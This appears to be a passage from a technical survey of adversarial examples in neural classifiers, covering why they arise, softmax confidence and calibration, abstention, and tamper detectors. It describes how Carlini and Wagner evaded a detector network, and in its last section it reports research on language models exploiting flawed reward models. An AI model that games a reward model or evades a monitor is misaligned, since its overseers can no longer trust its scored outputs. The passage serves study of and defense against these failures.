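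Vulnerability, measured by how much a perturbation increased the reconstruction error, rose as the networks became more crowded, but dipped temporarily when they stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions. Gorton and Lewis also tested the reverse effect and found that adversarial training made the networks less crowded as well as less vulnerable.

Stevinson and colleagues used a task like the three-input example and varied the number of classes and hidden units. The table gives robust accuracy.

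| Hidden units | 1 class per unit | 2 classes per unit | 3 classes per unit | 4 classes per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Adding classes also makes the task harder, but that can't explain the whole drop, because the network with ten classes and five hidden units had 87.2% robust accuracy, while the one with eight classes and two hidden units had only 11.1%. With as many hidden units as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no flip that left the true class unchanged. The figures of 98.7% and 92.0% are probably below 100% because of ordinary mistakes and perturbations that changed the true class.

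The evidence from larger networks is weaker. Gorton and Lewis could not control superposition in a ResNet-18, so they compared versions with different amounts of adversarial training. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that reconstructs a layer's output from a few active features. It reconstructed the more robust networks' outputs more accurately, which they take as a sign of less superposition. They could think of no other explanation, but a robust network may also ignore more of a picture's detail, which could make its outputs easier to reconstruct.

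Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer just before the class scores of a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10. With two units in this layer, the overlaps between class directions predicted how a perturbation would affect the other classes' scores, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten units, one for each class, the correlation fell to 0.16.

However, widening the layer hardly protected the network. At an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, accuracy was 11.5% with two units and 13.8% with ten. Accuracy on unaltered pictures was 57.6% and 89.1%, so the search flipped about 80% of the narrower network's correct labels and 85% of the wider one's. Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to argue that low capacity alone doesn't cause vulnerability. The figures also suggest that overlap in the last layer isn't the main cause of these flips, although there may still have been overlap in earlier layers.

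### Why the same perturbation can fool several networks

If the data contain fragile patterns, networks trained on similar data should learn many of the same ones, so a perturbation that reverses these patterns and fools one network should often fool the others too. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five network designs on altered pictures made with a ResNet-50 and labelled by the fixed rule. The designs that learned most from these pictures were also the most often fooled by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples after ordinary training. This result fits the explanation, though five designs are a small sample.

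Stevinson and colleagues found that these input changes don't always transfer between networks that use the same features. They trained small networks on the same task from different random starts and changed only which inputs tended to be active together.

| Inputs in the training data | Flips that transferred |
|---|---|
| active independently | 5% |
| active in pairs | 33% |
| active together with their neighbours in a fixed cycle | 98% |

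When the inputs were independent, each network could arrange its directions differently, so a perturbation that changed one network's label often failed on another. With the cycle, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement every time. One network's directions could still be rotated relative to another's, but rotation doesn't change the overlaps between directions, and the most damaging perturbation depends only on those overlaps.

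This might also explain Nakkiran's examples, which could exploit overlaps found in only one network. Stevinson and colleagues did not test that.

### Discarding most of the input

A classifier reduces thousands of numbers to one label, so it has to discard most of the information in its input. *An Information-Theoretic Explanation for the Adversarial Fragility of AI Classifiers* (2019) argues that this compression necessarily makes classifiers fragile. *Trust but Verify* (2019) illustrates the idea with a projection from many dimensions to a few, where a small change to the input can move the projected point into another label's region.

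*Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility in neural networks* (Gao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares neural networks with optimal classifiers by the smallest input change that flips each one's label. It shows mathematically that a network's robustness can be as little as 1/√d of an optimal classifier's, where d is the number of values in each input.

A simple case shows how such a factor can arise. Suppose all d inputs equal 1 in one class and −1 in the other. The most robust classifier uses the sign of the sum of all the inputs. For an example in the first class, the shortest ℓ2 change that reaches this classifier's boundary lowers each input by 1 and has length √d. A classifier that uses only the sign of the first input is equally accurate on these data, but lowering that input by 1 reaches its boundary. With 3,072 inputs, the two distances are 55.4 and 1.

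This case assumes that every input carries the same information and that the fragile classifier uses only one of them. A classifier that used the inputs evenly would do as well as the best classifier. A given network may therefore lose less than the full factor of 1/√d.

Compression also predicts missed changes. In the same case, someone could reverse the other 3,071 inputs without changing the fragile classifier's label.

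Gao and colleagues report that their theory matches experiments on trained networks, including some for ImageNet. In a University of Iowa announcement (2026), Lu says that fragility "isn't just because of some non-robust features in training data". A short version of the work has a more cautious title, *Feature Compression May Be the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility*. This title fits the evidence better, because showing that compression can cause severe fragility does not rule out other causes.

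### Larger pictures

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, measured how fragility changes with the number of input dimensions. They shrank the pictures in three collections to widths of 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels and trained 192 networks, each at a single width. The collections were VegSeed (vegetable seeds), Food-30 (dishes) and ResynthDB (generated pictures, which the networks had to match to one of ten image generators).

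For each network, they found the mean squared change that was enough to flip 90% of its correct labels. The table converts their figures for the most robust network at each width into a typical change per entry, in brightness levels, and a total ℓ2 length, where entries range from 0 to 1.

| Pictures | Per entry, width 64 | Per entry, width 400 | ℓ2 length, width 64 | ℓ2 length, width 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
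| VegSeed | 6.6 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food-30 | 4.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | 2.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

The change per entry shrank by a factor of 2.4 to 4.8, which supports the claim that flips become less visible in larger pictures. The total length of the change grew because a picture 400 pixels wide has 39 times as many entries. If the best possible classifier tolerated the same change per entry at every width, the change per entry would shrink by a factor of 6.25 for a network whose relative robustness fell as 1/√d. The measured decreases are smaller than this but in the predicted direction.

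The results fit other explanations too. Larger pictures contain more fine detail, which may give a network more fragile patterns to use. The largest loss was on ResynthDB, where Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suspect that networks rely on weaker cues. They leave open whether geometry, the data or the design of the networks causes the trend.

### Flips that geometry makes unavoidable

For some kinds of data, mathematicians can prove that a small change is enough to flip the label of most inputs. The proofs rely on the fact that, in a high-dimensional space, almost every point can be close to any region that isn't tiny.

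On a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions, the first coordinate of a random point averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. Suppose a classifier makes errors on the 1% of the sphere where this coordinate is highest. That region begins at about 2.33/√d, so a typical point is about 0.10 from an error when d is 500 and 0.01 when d is 50,000. In *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), Gilmer, Metz and colleagues studied two classes on concentric spheres. This distance argument does not apply to a classifier that makes no errors.

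Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, extend the result to perfect classifiers when the data are spread over a cube, with every input between 0 and 1. They assume that the classifier gives the class less than half of the cube's volume. Then the probability that an input of the class is already mislabelled, or has a flip within an ℓ2 distance of ε, is at least

1 − U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε),

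where U is the highest density of the class. If the class is spread evenly over the cube, U is 1, and a distance of 1 gives a probability of at least 99.3%. In a 224 × 224 colour picture, that distance is less than one brightness level per entry. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) proved that flips are also unavoidable for pictures that a smooth generator makes from normally distributed numbers.

Real classes are probably far from evenly spread. If a class uses only half the range of each of 3,072 inputs, it fills 1/2³⁰⁷² of the cube, so U is at least 2³⁰⁷². The formula then guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 26, more than the typical distance of 22.6 between two random images.

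Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated the volume of real classes by enclosing the pictures in boxes aligned with the main directions of variation. The volume shrank at least exponentially as the number of inputs grew, and the formula gave no guarantee for the changes that had flipped labels in their tests. For VegSeed, they made about 30,000 pictures per class by editing 300 originals, so the true volume could be larger. They cite Pal and colleagues, who prove that a robust classifier can exist if the classes are compact enough and far enough apart, though compactness alone is not sufficient.

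A simpler reply is that people still recognise natural pictures after small perturbations. A theorem about every classifier would also apply to people, so if flips were unavoidable at these perturbation sizes, people's labels should flip too. This is good evidence that the theorems don't apply to natural pictures, but not proof, because the perturbations were found by searching for changes that fool networks. No search can follow the gradient of a person's answers to find the smallest change that would mislead them.

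### Why random noise misses nearby flips

A classifier can resist random noise even when a small, deliberately chosen change would flip its label. Stevinson and colleagues collected ImageNet pictures that a classifier based on CLIP labelled correctly before an attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.02 and incorrectly after it. When they added random noise to the pictures instead, the classifier still labelled 98% of them correctly.

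If the boundary were flat and the noise were normally distributed with standard deviation σ per entry, a 2% error rate would put the boundary 2.05σ from the picture. In a 224 × 224 colour picture, the noise has a typical length of 388σ, about 190 times that distance, but the effects of its entries mostly cancel out, as in the linear argument. Even a 0.1% error rate would put the boundary only 3.1σ away.

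### Which explanations can be true together

Fragile patterns, superposition and the linear argument are compatible explanations. The data could determine which patterns a network learns, a shortage of dimensions could make it store them in overlapping directions, and small changes to many input values could then add up along those directions. Any of these could also contribute to the wide spread of accepted inputs that Salvatore and colleagues measured.

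The wrong-label experiment doesn't show whether fragile patterns or superposition cause the flips. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the perturbations activate useful features through the overlaps between features, and that a new network can learn from these combinations. A better test would reduce superposition throughout a real network while keeping the data the same. If flipping the label then required much larger input changes, superposition would be the more likely cause. Experiments on small networks can't settle the question, because their artificial data were not designed to contain fragile patterns like those in photographs.

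Fragile patterns and compression suggest different remedies. The classifier becomes more robust by ignoring an accurate but fragile input in the example with x₁ and x₂, but by using every input in the example with d equal inputs. The training set without fragile patterns supports the first remedy. The two remedies could still be compatible if robust networks use fewer patterns but detect each one from more pixels. Measuring how many pixels contribute to each feature before and after adversarial training would test this.

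Compression and unavoidable geometry can't both explain the same flip, because compression accounts only for flips that the optimal classifier would avoid, and even that classifier can't avoid the flips that geometry forces. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the best adversarially trained network has a robust accuracy of 73.71%, while an ordinary one has 0%. Unless stronger attacks greatly lower the 73.71% figure, most flips of ordinary networks at that budget are avoidable. A classifier with a higher certified accuracy at the same budget would show this for more images.

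## What a high confidence score means

Softmax computes a classifier's confidence score from the gaps between logits, so the score measures how far one class is ahead of the others. The formula has no term that lowers the score when an input is unlike anything in the training data. "Lion, 99%" can therefore be weaker evidence that a picture shows a lion than it seems to users, most of whom see only the label and the score.

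A classifier might give photographs of cats a logit of about 12 for "cat" and about 5 for "dog" and "ostrich". A picture of static might get −10 for "cat", −16 for "dog" and −17 for "ostrich", all far lower than the logits for the photographs. These low values could serve as a warning, but softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so it still gives "cat" a confidence of 99.7%.

Kardan and Stanley point out that ordinary training separates classes well but doesn't confine each class to the region around its examples. A flat border between cats and dogs extends without limit, and the classifier's confidence that an input is a cat keeps rising with distance from the border on the cat side, even far from any real example of a cat.

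### From a logit margin to a confidence score

Suppose the winning logit exceeds every other by at least κ. In the softmax sum, each rival then contributes at most e^−κ times as much as the winner, so with K classes

confidence ≥ 1 / (1 + (K − 1)e^−κ).

| Margin κ | Minimum confidence, 10 classes | Minimum confidence, 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 94.3% | 12.9% |
| 10 | 99.96% | 95.7% |
| 15 | 99.9997% | 99.97% |

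To guarantee a confidence of at least p with K classes, the margin must be at least ln((K − 1)p/(1 − p)). For 99% confidence, that is 6.8 with ten classes and 11.5 with 1,000.

Carlini and Wagner's attack searches for the smallest input change that produces a wrong label. Its setting κ is the minimum margin by which that label's logit must exceed every other label's, so an attacker can require 99% confidence as easily as a simple flip, though higher confidence takes a larger change. At a margin of about 20, nearly all their MNIST examples transferred to another network, and that margin guarantees more than 99.99999% confidence on the network under attack.

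In *An Ambiguity Measure for Recognizing the Unknowns in Deep Learning*, Yousefzadeh (2023) derives a bound of the same form from the distance to the nearest class boundary. The last hidden layer maps each input to a point, and flat boundaries divide the space of these points into classes. If a point is at least δ from the nearest boundary, the logit margin is at least δρ, where ρ is the smallest distance between the weight vectors of any two classes. For a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, ρ is 0.876, so every point at least 5.07 from the nearest boundary gets a confidence of at least 90%.

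The bound holds whether or not any training picture is nearby. Low confidence therefore indicates that an input is close to a boundary, not that it is unfamiliar. In this example, the box that bounds the space has a diameter of 110, while the region spanned by the training pictures has a diameter of 10.4. Some parts of the box may not correspond to any picture, so we can't infer from these figures how many unfamiliar pictures get high confidence.

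### Confidence far from the training data

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove that as almost any input x is scaled up by a growing factor α, moving it farther from the training data, the network's confidence in one of the classes approaches 100%. Their theorem covers networks built from fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, with ReLU units and the usual forms of pooling.

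The proof uses the fact that such a network divides the input space into a finite number of convex regions, and within each region every logit is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. A straight line that leaves a convex region can't return to it, so the line from the origin through x changes region a finite number of times and then stays in the last one. There, every logit changes at a constant rate as α grows. The class whose logit has the highest rate eventually overtakes the rest, and its lead grows without limit.

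Suppose the logits in the last region are 0.5α + 1 for "cat", 0.2α + 4 for "dog" and −0.1α + 2 for "ostrich".

| α | Cat | Dog | Ostrich | Label | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 4.2 | 1.9 | dog | 85.7% |
| 10 | 6 | 6 | 1 | tie | 49.8% |
| 20 | 11 | 8 | 0 | cat | 95.3% |
| 40 | 21 | 12 | −2 | cat | 99.99% |

The theorem requires that no two classes have identical weights in a region, because the gap between their logits would never grow if they did. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak condition for a normally trained network. "Almost any" excludes the rare directions in which the logits of two classes grow at the same highest rate.

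Dividing the logits by a constant doesn't help, because the gaps between them still grow without limit. Rejecting low-confidence labels doesn't help either. The behaviour depends on the network, though. In a radial basis function network, each logit is a sum of terms that shrink towards zero with distance from the training examples. Far from every training example, the logits are nearly equal, so each of the K classes gets a probability of about 1/K.

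Pixel values have limits, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to images. Hein and colleagues tested how much the theorem matters in practice by multiplying images of random noise until a network reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. They then clipped the values back to the valid range. On each of four datasets, the networks still assigned more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of the clipped images. With a factor of 8.1, clipping sets about 88% of the values in a noise image to the maximum, so the clipped images are mostly white with scattered specks.

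### Lowering confidence on noise

As a remedy, Hein and colleagues propose adding noise images to the training data and training the network to give all classes the same probability on them. Half the noise images come from shuffled training pictures and half from random values, and all are blurred. A stronger version, called ACET, searches near each noise image for the one on which the network is most confident, and trains on that instead. The search can change each pixel value by up to 0.3.

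The table shows the average confidence of three CIFAR-10 networks in whichever label they chose.

| Input | Ordinary training | Noise added | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test pictures | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| photographs of house numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| noise after a search for high confidence | 100% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
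| adversarial examples | 100% | 100% | 63.3% |

Testing on random noise alone can be misleading. The network in the second column had the lowest possible confidence on such noise, but a search starting from the same kind of noise easily found images that it labeled with near certainty. ACET withstood this search without losing accuracy on ordinary pictures. It brought no improvement on the CIFAR-100 photographs, which show objects from other classes but resemble the training pictures much more than noise does.

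The theorem still applies to networks trained with ACET. ACET raised the median scaling factor needed for 99.9% confidence from 8.1 to 45.3 on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 the factor stayed at 9.9. After clipping, 3.4% of the scaled noise images for the CIFAR-10 network and 50.2% of those for the house-number network still got more than 95% confidence.

### What calibration promises

Researchers usually measure calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, with the expected calibration error. They group labels by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. If one group has 60% of the labels, with 95% average confidence and 90% accuracy, and the other group has 70% average confidence and 70% accuracy, the error is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 0, or 3 percentage points.

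Temperature scaling is a common way to correct confidence scores. *Sensitivity Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as learning one number, T, that rescales the logits to improve calibration on held-out examples. Dividing the logits 2, 1 and 0 by T = 2 gives 1, 0.5 and 0, which lowers the confidence from 66.5% to 50.6% but doesn't change the label.

The same score can mean different things on different networks. Salvatore and colleagues note that robust CIFAR-10 networks typically assign 60% to 70% confidence to correct labels, while ordinary networks often assign 95% or more.

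Whether a classifier is calibrated depends on where its inputs come from. A malware detector might be calibrated on a test set in which half the files are malicious. Among files it scores at 90%, malicious ones then outnumber harmless ones by 9 to 1. If only 1% of the files in use are malicious, there are 99 harmless files for each malicious one instead of one, so the ratio becomes 9 to 99. A score of 90% now means an 8.3% chance that the file is malicious, even though no one has altered any file. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) notes that one can estimate the new class frequencies without labels and correct for them, provided that the files within each class look the same as before.

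A search breaks that condition because it selects inputs for their scores. Suppose 99% of natural inputs above some confidence threshold have the property. If 5% of the high-scoring inputs come from a search that keeps the property absent, the share with the property falls to 0.95 × 99%, or 94.05%. If half come from the search, the share falls to 49.5%. Raising the threshold until 99.9% of natural high scorers have the property raises these shares only to 94.9% and 49.95%, if the search supplies the same fraction of inputs above the new threshold.

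Testing on random inputs can miss high-confidence false labels that a deliberate search would find. If one in 100,000 variations of an input gets such a label, a tester who tries 1,000 at random has a 99% chance of finding none. Someone who tries a million and keeps the highest-scoring ones can expect to find about ten, and a gradient search needs far fewer attempts.

### Rejecting labels with low confidence

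A classifier that is allowed to abstain can pass uncertain cases to a person. This works under attack only if wrong labels get lower confidence than right ones. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), a ResNet-18 had an average confidence of 63.77% in its wrong labels under a 100-step PGD attack. An added module changed this average to 87.23% in one mode and 43.78% in another. The lower average helps a fixed threshold catch wrong labels, but the module may also lower confidence in correct labels, so we also need to know how many of those fall below the threshold.

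Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, compared classifiers trained with six published forms of adversarial training and allowed to abstain. The training had made labels harder to flip, but on CIFAR-10 pictures attacked with AutoAttack, three strong methods could still accept only 18% to 26% of the pictures at a 5% risk of error.

Sournac and colleagues also report that better robust accuracy can come with less useful uncertainty estimates. They measure the share of all pictures that a classifier accepts and gets wrong, averaged over every possible threshold. Moving from plain adversarial training to the newer IKL-AT method raised the average of ordinary and robust accuracy from 68.05% to 69.90%, but it also raised the share of accepted errors from 7.85% to 8.00%. The increase came from unaltered pictures, where the share rose from about 3.2% to 4.2%.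 On attacked pictures it fell from 12.5% to 11.8%, so this comparison doesn't show that IKL-AT made confidence less useful under attack.

Their own method lets the network's output show a lack of evidence. The network outputs a non-negative amount of evidence for each class, and the method adds 1 to each amount and divides by the new total to get probabilities. With three classes, evidence of 8, 0 and 1 gives probabilities of 75%, 8.3% and 16.7%, and no evidence gives each class a third. The picture of static with three very negative logits would therefore not get a near-certain label. During training, a search looks for perturbations that distort the evidence, and the network is trained to keep its evidence stable under them.

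Compared with the best earlier method, this method raised average accuracy from 70.29% to 71.84% and lowered the share of accepted errors from 7.68% to 6.52%. The tests used AutoAttack and PGD, which search for input changes that produce a wrong label, but not specifically one that passes a confidence threshold. A search that raised the evidence for a wrong class might get more errors past the threshold.

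### Training for low confidence on perturbed inputs

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, tested rejecting low-confidence inputs as a defense against searches for high-confidence errors. Standard adversarial training teaches a network to give the correct label with high confidence everywhere within the perturbation budget. They suspect this is why it fails just outside the budget, because high confidence can't sensibly be extended to every input beyond it. Their method, CCAT, instead trains the network to become less confident as the perturbation grows.

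For each training picture, a search finds the perturbation δ that gives some wrong class the highest probability. The network then learns to give the correct class a probability of

λ + (1 − λ)/K, where λ = (1 − ‖δ‖∞/ε)¹⁰,

and each other class (1 − λ)/K. With ten classes, a perturbation a tenth as large as the budget gives λ = 0.35, so the target for the correct class is 41%. At half the budget it is already 10.1%, and at the full budget all classes get 10%. Half of each training batch consists of unaltered pictures with their usual labels.

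Stutz and colleagues set each network's confidence threshold so that it rejected at most 1% of correctly labelled, unaltered pictures. They attacked each test picture with up to seven kinds of search and many restarts, and kept the wrong answer with the highest confidence. The table gives the error rate on CIFAR-10 among the pictures that could pass the threshold. Both defended networks were trained only with ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.03.

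| Attack | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | CCAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 7.4% | 15.5% | 6.7% |
| ℓ∞, budget 0.03 | 100% | 62.7% | 68.4% |
| ℓ∞, budget 0.06 | 100% | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| ℓ2, budget 2 | 100% | 98.4% | 52.2% |
| ℓ1, budget 24 | 100% | 98.4% | 58.8% |
| ℓ0, budget 10 | 84.7% | 74.4% | 23.0% |

A confidence threshold achieves little on an ordinary network, as the first column shows. CCAT was slightly worse than adversarial training against the perturbations used in training, but much better against perturbations measured by other norms, and it lost less accuracy on unperturbed images. CCAT also rejected every image from a search that started with random noise, while 83.3% of these images passed the ordinary network's threshold.

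CCAT is still far from reliable, since more than half of the pictures that could pass under the ℓ2 attack got a wrong label. Its reported error rates may also understate the problem. On the house-number dataset, the best single search produced an error rate of 23.6%, but taking the worst result from all the searches raised it to 39.1%. For adversarial training, the corresponding rates were 52.1% and 56.0%. Because even the best single search missed many of CCAT's errors, other searches may well find more.

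### Detectors for altered inputs

Another approach is to add a detector that rejects inputs showing signs of tampering, however confident the classifier is. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten detectors from seven papers. Some used a second network, some looked for statistical differences, and others blurred the picture and compared the results.

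Six of the ten detectors were much less effective than their designers had believed, even against a strong attack that wasn't tailored to them. When Carlini and Wagner tailored an attack to each detector, five gave no protection, three made the attack slightly harder, and two helped only on simple datasets.

One of the detectors was a separate network trained to recognise adversarial examples. On MNIST, it caught 98% of them when the search ignored it. To evade it, Carlini and Wagner combined the two networks into one classifier with an extra class for "altered". If D is the detector's output, positive for an altered picture, the logit for the extra class is

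(D + 1) × highest logit of the original classifier.

With a highest logit of 6 and D = 0.5, the extra class gets 9 and wins, so the combined classifier rejects the picture. With D = −0.5, the extra class gets 3 and the original label stands. The usual search for a chosen label then works on the combined classifier unchanged, because any picture that gets an ordinary label also gets past the detector. The search succeeded every time, with an average ℓ2 change of 2.31, compared with 2.05 without a detector.

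On CIFAR-10, detectors of this kind failed even against attacks that weren't tailored to them. A detector that caught 70% of the adversarial examples also rejected 40% of the natural images.

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, offers a reason to doubt such detectors before anyone attacks them. He proves that a detector that works for perturbations up to ε can serve to build a classifier that resists perturbations up to ε/2. The new classifier labels an input z as follows:

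```
run the detector and classifier on z
if they accept z:     return its label
otherwise:            look for any input within ε/2 of z
                      that they accept, and return its label
if there is none:     return a random label
```

Suppose the detector accepts an original picture x with the right label, and either rejects or correctly labels every input within ε of x. Let z be an input within ε/2 of x. If the detector accepts z, its label is right. If it rejects z, then x is an accepted input within ε/2 of z. Any other accepted input the procedure finds within ε/2 of z is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so its label is also right.

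A claim that a system handles 90% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly at a budget of 8/255 implies a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255. When Tramèr wrote, the best comparable classifier reached about 79%. He applied the same conversion to 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any known.

The proof leaves open the possibility of a good detector without a practical robust classifier. The classifier it constructs has to search for an acceptable input near z, which can take an infeasible amount of computation with a neural network. Tramèr considers such a detector unlikely, because current evidence suggests that lack of data limits robustness more than lack of computation, and his construction needs no extra data. A classifier that resists changes of up to ε/2 can also be converted into a detector for changes of up to ε, which rejects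 every input that has a differently labelled neighbour within ε/2.

### Attacks on the confidence score itself

An attacker can also change the confidence without changing the label. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) adapts two such calibration attacks from images to networks that classify the nodes of a graph. One narrows the gap in confidence between the top class and the runner-up, and the other raises the confidence in the top class. Neither attack lowers robust accuracy, because no label changes. If a hospital sends uncertain cases to a doctor, the first attack could send the doctor many easy cases, and the second could keep the doctor from seeing a case with a wrong label.

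A lower calibration error under attack doesn't prove that a model's confidence scores have become more trustworthy. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) studied the confidence that language models report in words. GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B were already poorly calibrated before the attacks. The attacks raised GPT-4's calibration error in most cases. For Llama, they could appear to lower it, probably because the model had been overconfident and the attacks reduced its confidence.

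Several methods are designed to improve both calibration and robustness. *Sensitivity Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models* points out that adversarial training alone doesn't explicitly require good calibration on perturbed inputs. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) reports a training method for CLIP that had higher robust accuracy and lower calibration error than earlier methods when tested with AutoAttack at a perturbation limit of 2/255.

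Proven bounds on calibration error don't depend on how strong a tested attack was. Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, found that attacks can significantly harm calibration and derived bounds on how bad calibration can get within a perturbation budget. *CalCErt* (2026) applies the idea to medical images, with separate bounds for each confidence group and no retraining. It reports bounds tight enough to be useful across 220 combinations of task, perturbation and network. These bounds cover only small changes to inputs like those in the test set, so they don't apply to a picture built from noise or to a change in how often each disease occurs.

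### When training maximises the score

A search can select inputs by score without anyone intending an attack. Developers of language models often train a reward model, a network that scores the quality of responses, on people's choices between pairs of responses. They then train the language model to produce responses with high scores. The reward model's accuracy on ordinary responses is weak evidence of its accuracy on the responses that this training eventually favours, for the same reason that calibration on natural pictures is weak evidence of calibration on adversarial examples.

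Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Asking people to judge every response would have been expensive, so they used one large reward model as the standard of quality and trained smaller ones on its judgements. As they selected responses more strongly for a small model's score, the large model's score for those responses rose and then fell.

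In the simplest form of selection, one generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that the gain in quality closely followed

gain = d(a − bd), with d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n).

Here d measures how far selection has shifted the responses from the language model's usual ones, and a and b depend on the reward model. With the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.25, the gain is 0.83 for n = 10, peaks at 1.00 for n = 147 and drops to 0.81 for n = 10,000. The reward model's average score for the chosen response keeps rising as n grows. In the experiments, quality rose further before declining when the reward models were larger or had more training data. The standard used to measure quality was itself a learned model, so its scores are only a substitute for human judgement.

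In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), Bukharin, Qian and colleagues trained a language model to write low-quality responses that a reward model scored highly and that were unlike the reward model's training data. This worked even on very large reward models, including one with 340 billion parameters. Adding these responses to the training data made the reward models more robust, and language models could then train against them for longer before the quality of their responses fell.
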